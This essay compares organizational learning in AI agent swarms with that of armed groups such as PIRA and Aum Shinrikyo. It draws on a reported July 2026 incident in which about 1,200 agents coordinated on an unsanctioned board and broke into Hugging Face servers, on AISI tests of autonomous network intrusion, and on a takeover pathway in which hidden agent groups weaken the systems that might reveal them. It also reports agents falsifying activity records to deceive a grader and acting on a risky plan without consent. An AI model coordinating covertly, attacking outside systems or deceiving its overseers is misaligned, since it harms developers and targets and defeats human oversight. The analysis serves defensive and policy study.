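About ten hours after the board began, an agent with a large budget joined it and soon began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this one. The agent reasoned early on that too many others were duplicating each other's work.

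Others made themselves "owners" of shared resources, took separate "lanes" of a larger project, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep one another from interfering. In one case an owner stopped responding while its team was waiting for it to restore a missing file. Another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead because nobody had replied.

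Nobody designed these habits in advance, and some took several attempts to catch on. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Other agents copied that version, and by 13 July almost 20,000 messages had gone through mailboxes.

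Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced the result and posted its own version. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects that day to join in, and within hours the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents coordinated the rest and assigned them to separate lines of work. The shift made the group's efforts less varied and did not get the agents what they were looking for.

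### What remains when an instance stops

Anything an instance has learned is lost when it stops unless it has been saved somewhere else. The agent that started the message board prepared for this. When the agent with the large budget introduced itself and turned out to have the same task, the older agent sent it a file of findings and work in progress. The newcomer noted in its reasoning that it could skip a check the older agent had already made. Written notes can also preserve mistakes. The older agent passed on its mistaken belief about the grader, and the newcomer went on to organize hundreds of agents around it.

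Agents also saved copies of their notes on the board in case their own workspaces restarted. Anyone who found this material could use much of it, because it included programs and data as well as messages. The investigators identified 5,855 files on the board but could decode only 4,489, and many of the rest were corrupted or incomplete.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, although the remaining agents could still read the messages. The loss of the coordinators may not have been the only reason, because the attack had produced little that helped with the grader. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

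Some of the group's knowledge outlived the agents that created it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice. The investigators did not follow this later set because its activity fell outside the agreed study dates, so it is unclear what else those agents reused.

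A shared store can also disappear at once. Agents had been leaving messages for one another before July, but on 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the system that held the messages, which erased them. Two days later, new agents had set up another board, apparently without any notes from the earlier agents. They may have acquired the habit in training, in which case every new instance would inherit it. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards, and one researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the new agents had inherited such a habit.

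The ExploitGym runs were tests, which normally leave the weights fixed, so a new instance without access to the board would know none of this unless OpenAI had since trained the model on it. But a program can change the weights during a task. In a 2024 competition on the first version of the ARC puzzles, entrants used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains the model on the puzzle it is trying to solve. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this a breakthrough, and the method raised the best score to 53.5%. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers normally cannot retrain it this way, because the company keeps the weights. An agent running on a model with published weights could try if it had enough computing power.

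## Whether AI attackers differ in kind or only in speed

Most of what the agents did in July 2026 has a counterpart in the history of armed groups. The agents pooled discoveries, misread their failures, divided up the work and achieved much less after their coordinators stopped. But they did in a week what took PIRA years, without recruiting anyone or meeting. Some observers think AI attackers learn as human attackers do, only faster. Others see a new kind of attacker, because whoever runs an AI model can make copies of it. People who study weapons and wars add that AI may not speed up learning much when an attack has to happen in the physical world.

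### The case that only the speed is new

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used AI agents in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. By its estimate, the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a Wall Street Journal commentary on the case, described the added automation and speed as "to be expected" and Anthropic's use of AI to detect and stop the campaign as more notable.

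Tests of AI models show large gains in speed. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Today, the model took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering problem (working out how a finished program functions). AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. If every step of a campaign sped up by the same factor, Aum Shinrikyo's five years would shrink to 26 days. The sequence of events could still be the same, with early failures, quarrels about their causes and a few lasting lessons. Defenders who know how armed groups learn would then know what to look for, but they would have to look much sooner.

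Automated attacks are also older than AI agents. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls SQL Slammer, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer in January 2003. The investment bank where he worked in security disconnected from the internet for a week while it repaired the flaw the worm used. Healey expects AI to return cybersecurity, for a while, to those days, when widespread flaws caused more trouble than deceptive intrusions. Slammer needed no members to spread it, so labour had already stopped limiting the number of crude attacks. But every copy did the same thing, and repairing one flaw protected a computer from all of them. An AI agent can try something else once a flaw is repaired, so the worm is a good precedent for the number of attacks but a poor one for learning.

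### The case for a new kind of attacker

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, published a personal retrospective in late August 2026 on what she had got wrong before she saw the records. She found about 1,200 agents working in large teams, when she had assumed that a few had escaped separately. The agents also often helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks, and some ended their own runs early so that others could use the results. She had expected them to look out for themselves.

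Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra wrote that, compared with such cases, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The path she has in mind starts with a group of agents inside an AI company that keeps itself running without the company's knowledge, weakens the systems that might reveal it, and brings in newer, more capable models as the company builds them. Cotra thought leading agents could probably establish such a group within six months, by about the end of February 2027, but she did not forecast a takeover by then.

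If she is right, these groups would differ from armed groups in how they gain skill. Aum had one good chemist and never found a suitable biologist, whereas a hidden group of agents could gain a better expert in every subject each time its developer finished a new model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by how long human experts need. At that rate, an attacker who only switched to the latest model, without learning from experience, would manage tasks nearly six times as long after a year.

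Cotra's argument depends heavily on whether new models would join the group and side with it against the developer that had just trained them. About 5% of the agents on the July message board ran on models other than the main one, and a later set of agents adopted one of the group's habits, so mixed membership is possible. But those agents had similar tasks and the same reason to cooperate. A model trained after the incident, by a company that had studied it, might behave differently.

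She also observed that the agents did not leave the work to others, so they avoided one of the problems that Shapiro found in armed groups, whose leaders and operatives want different things. Copies of one model with the same instructions have less to disagree about. But they still have different information, and one of the July agents went ahead with a risky plan before the others had replied.

Another difference is that a model may already have the skill in its weights. In January 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized a publicly documented flaw and exploited it without looking anything up or making repeated attempts. Schneier (2026) wrote that models were improving faster than he had expected and that this would be "a major power shift in cybersecurity". PIRA's engineers started with reference books and needed years of practice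 to build a good mortar. The agent in Schneier's example needed no practice for that step, so a group of such agents would be dangerous from the first day and show no learning during the campaign.

### Doubts about the comparison itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the picture of AI that makes such fears seem natural. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the incidents of summer 2026 at length. They place themselves between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has mostly seen the incidents as a crisis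 of alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

Their view suggests that the organization whose learning is worth studying is OpenAI, which decided to launch tens of thousands of agents, gave them tasks that were partly impossible, and ran them in an environment that did not contain them. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues more bluntly that the agents were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators were too ready to repeat the industry's stories about the power of its products.

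These criticisms explain fairly well how poor restrictions made the attack possible. They explain less well what happened once the agents were in contact, when techniques found by one agent spread to dozens of others. Something besides poor restrictions must account for how much more the group could do on 13 July than on 8 July.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the events as three successive "secret AI civilizations", each wiped out and then reborn from its predecessor. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that such language misleads, although Seth agrees that the agents did bad things and that companies must improve their testing. The objection also applies to comparisons with terrorist groups, because words like "leader" and "sacrifice" imply motives that nobody has established in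 a machine. The comparison is safest when limited to things an outsider can check, such as whether an agent that read another's notes could then do what the other had done.

### Where attacks need a body

Kempkey and colleagues give reasons to expect much less change in ordinary violence. They judge that AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical obstacles to carrying one out remain. They stress that they are judging the direction of each change, not its size.

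They also identify a benefit that fits Shapiro's findings on secrecy. An attacker who uses AI combines, in their words, "the adaptability of human guidance with the operational security of working alone". Asking a model avoids the risky meeting with an experienced member, though the company running the model may keep a record. In physical attacks, then, AI may reduce the danger of getting advice without reducing the practice needed to use it.

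### Twelve hundred copies and no recruits

The next few passages use simple arithmetic to help show what the disagreement is about. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what any attacker could do.

In Clauset and Gleditsch's growth model, a group attacks more often because each attack brings in recruits, who form new cells. Suppose an AI agent needs 124 days to prepare an attack, which is the median gap after a real group's first attack. If someone ran 1,200 copies, each as slow and unskilled as the original, together they would attack every two and a half hours without any recruitment. A human group that gained one cell from every attack could reach the same pace, but it would need 1,199 attacks and about 950 days to grow from one cell to 1,200, a growth period the copies would not need.

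Suppose also that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A single cell would wait 34 years on average for its first success, while the 1,200 copies would have about twelve successes every 124 days. Anyone who counted successful attacks would conclude that the attacker had become much more capable, even though no agent had learned anything. The same arithmetic applies to very destructive attacks, so an attacker that makes many more attempts could do far more damage without individual attacks becoming more destructive.

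### The assumption that attacks cannot be automated

This calculation contradicts an assumption behind Clauset and Gleditsch's model, that the production of terrorist events "cannot be automated". If it could, they reason, a group could carry out any number of attacks without growing, like a factory that runs with almost no staff. They thought better technology could loosen the limit that a group's size puts on its attacks, but not remove it.

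They had doubts only about attacks by computer, which they call "an interesting case" because it was unclear how far machines could plan and carry them out. In 2012 they guessed that the labour constraint would persist for these attacks in a much weaker form, and that the attacks would probably not be scalable "without advances in general artificial intelligence".

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed looks like the weaker form they expected. If agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, people did the remaining 10–20%, and the same number of people could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Adding agents beyond that would not raise the number further, because the attackers' working hours would still limit it.

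A test AISI reported in December 2026 went further. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the network took five months to design, build and secure, that AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. No person helped the models during the test.

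| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 a run, the seven million dollars that Aum spent on its election campaign would pay for more than 40,000 runs. In this setting, at least, labour had almost stopped limiting the number of attempts. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber risk also depends on the absence of labour. A model reaches that level if it can find and use unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models.

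Earlier in the year, every model had struggled with a much easier network. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Models improved after that because developers trained new ones, and nobody had to gain experience of attacking networks. A threat model written in April with a fixed rating for AI attackers would have been out of date by the end of the year.

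The models also did some learning during the runs. According to Constantin, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This resembles what PIRA's engineers did with their mortars, except that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted less than a day.

### What the test left out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released model.

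The absence of defenders matters most for a comparison with armed groups. Fear of the police repeatedly interrupted Aum's work, and PIRA had to keep redesigning its bombs. AISI's models faced no such pressure and could make mistakes without consequences, much as a group can in a safe haven.

Speed alone may let an attacker succeed far more often against defenders who work at the old pace, because they have less time to notice it. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. A run lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would go unnoticed about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance is about 20%, and for its quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, it is 57%. The 10% is invented, and a faster intruder may also be noisier, which would raise the hourly chance of detection.

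Defenders can become faster too. According to Hugging Face's account of the July attack, quoted in AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026), AI tools that sort security alerts first drew attention to the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened.

Agents also still fail often on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, used challenges built on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those rated elite. Its higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests the ratings are rough. The same model had never failed a completed run on AISI's simulated network, so a perfect record in one simulation is weak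 evidence of how it would do against the best-protected targets.

### How skill passes from one copy to another

An armed group can add fighters only by recruiting and training them. An AI attacker can multiply a skill in three ways, which differ in how much of the skill they transfer.

Copying a model's weights transfers everything it learned in training, including abilities that nobody, the model included, could explain in words. A person needs days or years of practice to acquire a somatic skill, but the nearest equivalent in an AI model is a set of numbers that a computer can copy as easily as a text file. The difference between explicit and tacit knowledge, which explains much about armed groups, therefore hardly matters when someone copies the whole model.

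A new AI instance that starts from a copy of another instance's context has what the other has found out so far, and continues as if it had done the work itself. PIRA's director of engineering, Gabriel Cleary, could teach others, but the group could not copy his fifteen years of memories into another person. However, a copied context also includes any mistaken beliefs the original instance has picked up.

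Writing notes or programs for others transfers the least knowledge, but it works between different models. Most knowledge moved this way in July, when nearly 100 agents used working code that came from one of them. This method is the closest to armed groups' use of manuals and has some of the same limits, since the writer has to notice what is worth recording and the reader has to be able to use it.

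### When experience adds up and when it does not

How much 1,200 copies gain from one another depends on when they make their attempts. Take a learning exponent of b = 0.57, which Johnson's line gives for a province whose first gap lasted 100 days. That figure probably reflects growing numbers as well as growing skill, so it is generous to treat it as learning alone. Suppose the first attempt at some task takes 100 hours. If a single agent makes 1,200 attempts in a row and remembers everything, the last one takes

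100 × 1200^(−0.57) ≈ 1.8 hours,

which is about 2% of the time of the first. But the whole series takes about 4,700 hours, or more than six months.

If 1,200 copies start at the same moment, they all finish after 100 hours, so none can learn from the others' results during its own attempt. The group makes 1,200 attempts without becoming more skilled, though it then has 1,200 results to study.

Attackers could send the copies in waves instead. In the table below, each of twelve waves has 100 copies and starts when the previous wave has finished and shared its results.

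| Arrangement | Time for all 1,200 attempts | Time the last attempts take |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt after another | About 4,700 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 1,200 copies at once | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Twelve waves, every attempt teaches something new | About 135 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Twelve waves, each wave teaches one lesson | About 510 hours | 24 hours |

When every attempt teaches something new, sending copies in waves takes only 35 hours longer than a single mass attempt, and the last copies are as quick as an agent with months of experience. No armed group could do this, because its cells cannot brief one another fully and at once.

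The advantage shrinks if the copies are too similar. A hundred agents with the same weights and notes may well try the same thing, fail in the same way, and learn only one lesson between them. The July agents probably had part of the advantage. Some duplicated each other's work, but they also divided up tasks and shared partial results as they went, which amounts to using many small waves.

### Waiting for the physical world

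AI speeds up learning less when each attempt has to wait for something outside a computer. Suppose that 80% of a 100-day cycle is spent waiting, for example for a delivery, an experiment or a journey, and the other 20% goes to planning and analysis. An AI system that did the planning and analysis ten times as fast would shorten the cycle to 82 days. Even if it did them instantly, the cycle would still take 80 days, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of 1.25.

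Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law, and its result is very sensitive to the share of time spent waiting. With 20% waiting, the maximum speedup is a factor of 5, and with 5% it is 20. By Danzig's rule of thumb, biological weapons take the longest to make, so an AI system would presumably shorten a biologist's cycle by the smallest proportion. An agent on a computer network waits a few seconds between actions.

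The factor of 1.25 limits how quickly each attempt can follow the last, but not how many attempts the attacker needs. Suppose a human group succeeds on its tenth attempt, at 124 days each, for a total of 1,240 days. An AI attacker that chose its experiments well enough to succeed on the fifth attempt, and cut each cycle to 99 days, would need about 500 days. That is about two and a half times as fast, and most of the gain comes from choosing better experiments. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games show the result of every move. On real laboratory decisions, where results are ambiguous, the best agents often chose the wrong next experiment.

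Running many attempts in parallel is also harder outside a computer. A thousand copies of a model can plan a thousand experiments overnight, but each experiment needs its own materials, space and helpers. Adding experiments adds people who may talk and purchases that leave records. An AI attacker that relied on people would still be limited by labour, and would face the same secrecy problems that have slowed armed groups.

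AI models may also be weaker in the physical world than on a network. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks among the weaknesses of leading systems. The claim about error recovery soon became outdated, since the models AISI tested repaired their own tools in runs lasting many hours. But that test took place on a computer network, so it gives no reason to revise the claim about physical space.

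### Which of the old measures still work

RAND's researchers designed their measures against organizational learning for use on human groups. Some of these measures are much less effective against an attacker that can copy its members, while others may be more effective.

Removing the people who lead a group's learning did real damage to PIRA's missile project because only one engineer had the necessary skill. Among AI agents, any instance that can read a coordinator's notes could take over its work, and the attacker could start a replacement within minutes. The July group became much less active when its coordinators stopped, so removing coordinators can still work, but only if their notes are also lost or nobody restarts the coordinators.

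When a model already contains most of the written knowledge it needs, limiting access to that knowledge means controlling who has the weights. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that models with published weights trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on "The Last Ones". If the length of task that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly triples in seven. The lag gives defenders a limited time to repair flaws. AISI cautions that the recent lag can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps made by the newest closed ones.

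A company can best keep helpful technology from attackers while it runs the model on its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, limit the number of copies and close accounts. A developer that publishes its weights loses these controls over copies that others run. Published models can also be far cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for a long network test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same test cost $46 with another open model, GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones".

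Breaking connections between members probably works better against agents than it did against the Red Brigades or PIRA. Members of a cell that loses touch with its leaders still remember their training and can talk to one another. An instance that cannot reach the shared store has only its weights and its context. The July agents had to start again without notes after OpenAI happened to erase their early messages. In the table of waves, cutting the connections would hold every attempt at 100 hours, but it would not reduce the number of attempts, so 1,200 isolated copies could still attack every two and a half hours.

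Defenders can make learning harder by changing their defences often and unpredictably, but this works less well against agents because of their speed. A monthly change may trouble an armed group that attacks every few weeks, whereas an agent could make thousands of attempts between changes. Withholding information about results looks more promising. PIRA could read about most of its attacks in the newspapers. The July agents never learned how the grader had marked the other agents, and they spent days on a problem that did not exist. The lack of feedback was accidental, and it also pushed them towards Hugging Face, which shows how risky it would be to confuse an attacker on purpose.

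Denying a safe haven would keep much of its value against AI attackers, but their haven would be unmonitored computers and a place to practise. An AI attacker that had the weights of a capable model could build its own practice networks, as AISI did, and fail on them repeatedly without alerting anyone.

### Weak points that armed groups do not have

Terrorists can hide in a farmhouse with no electricity, but every copy of a model needs computing power for as long as it runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 1,200 runs would come to about $200,000, which is trivial for a government and a serious expense for a small gang. An attacker that rents the computers leaves accounts and payments behind, and one that steals them has to keep the owners from noticing. The most important difference is that no police force has ever arrested an entire movement at once, while whoever controls the machines can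 stop a thousand instances in the same second, as seems to have happened to many of the July agents.

Clauset and Gleditsch recommended limiting the growth of a group's fighting wing, which they called "starving the beast". The equivalent for AI agents would be to limit computing power or the number of instances that may work together. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to outlaw large swarms because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. Such a law would restrain companies more than criminals, and it would forbid much ordinary work, since companies already use thousands of agents on research problems. A cap enforced by the firms that rent out computing power would reach more attackers, though not those with their own machines.

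Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Suppose again that an attack has a 1% chance of success. If the outcome depends on luck that differs from run to run, 1,200 copies are practically certain to succeed at least once. If it depends on whether the model has the right idea, either every copy has it or none does, and the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is still 1%. Real cases lie between these extremes. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's network took a third as long as its median run, so copies of one model do not all behave alike. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and more copies might not have helped.

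Because the instances share faults, a defense that stops one is likely to stop many others, as repairing one flaw did against the worm of 2003. An attacker could protect itself by mixing several models, but some members would be weaker and cooperation would be more difficult. Armed groups already have this variety because their recruits have lived different lives. Shared notes add to the danger for the attacker, since one wrong entry can mislead every instance that reads it, as happened with the July agents' belief about their grader.

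Agents that learn from one another through text also leave that text behind. ETA's stored papers helped police in a series of raids, and the July agents left tens of thousands of messages and files. Investigators could follow the agents' learning almost hour by hour, which nobody has been able to do for Aum or PIRA. Cotra warns that this may not last. She found that some of the agents had tried to falsify records of their own activity to deceive the automated grader, and she thinks future groups could do the same to deceive people.
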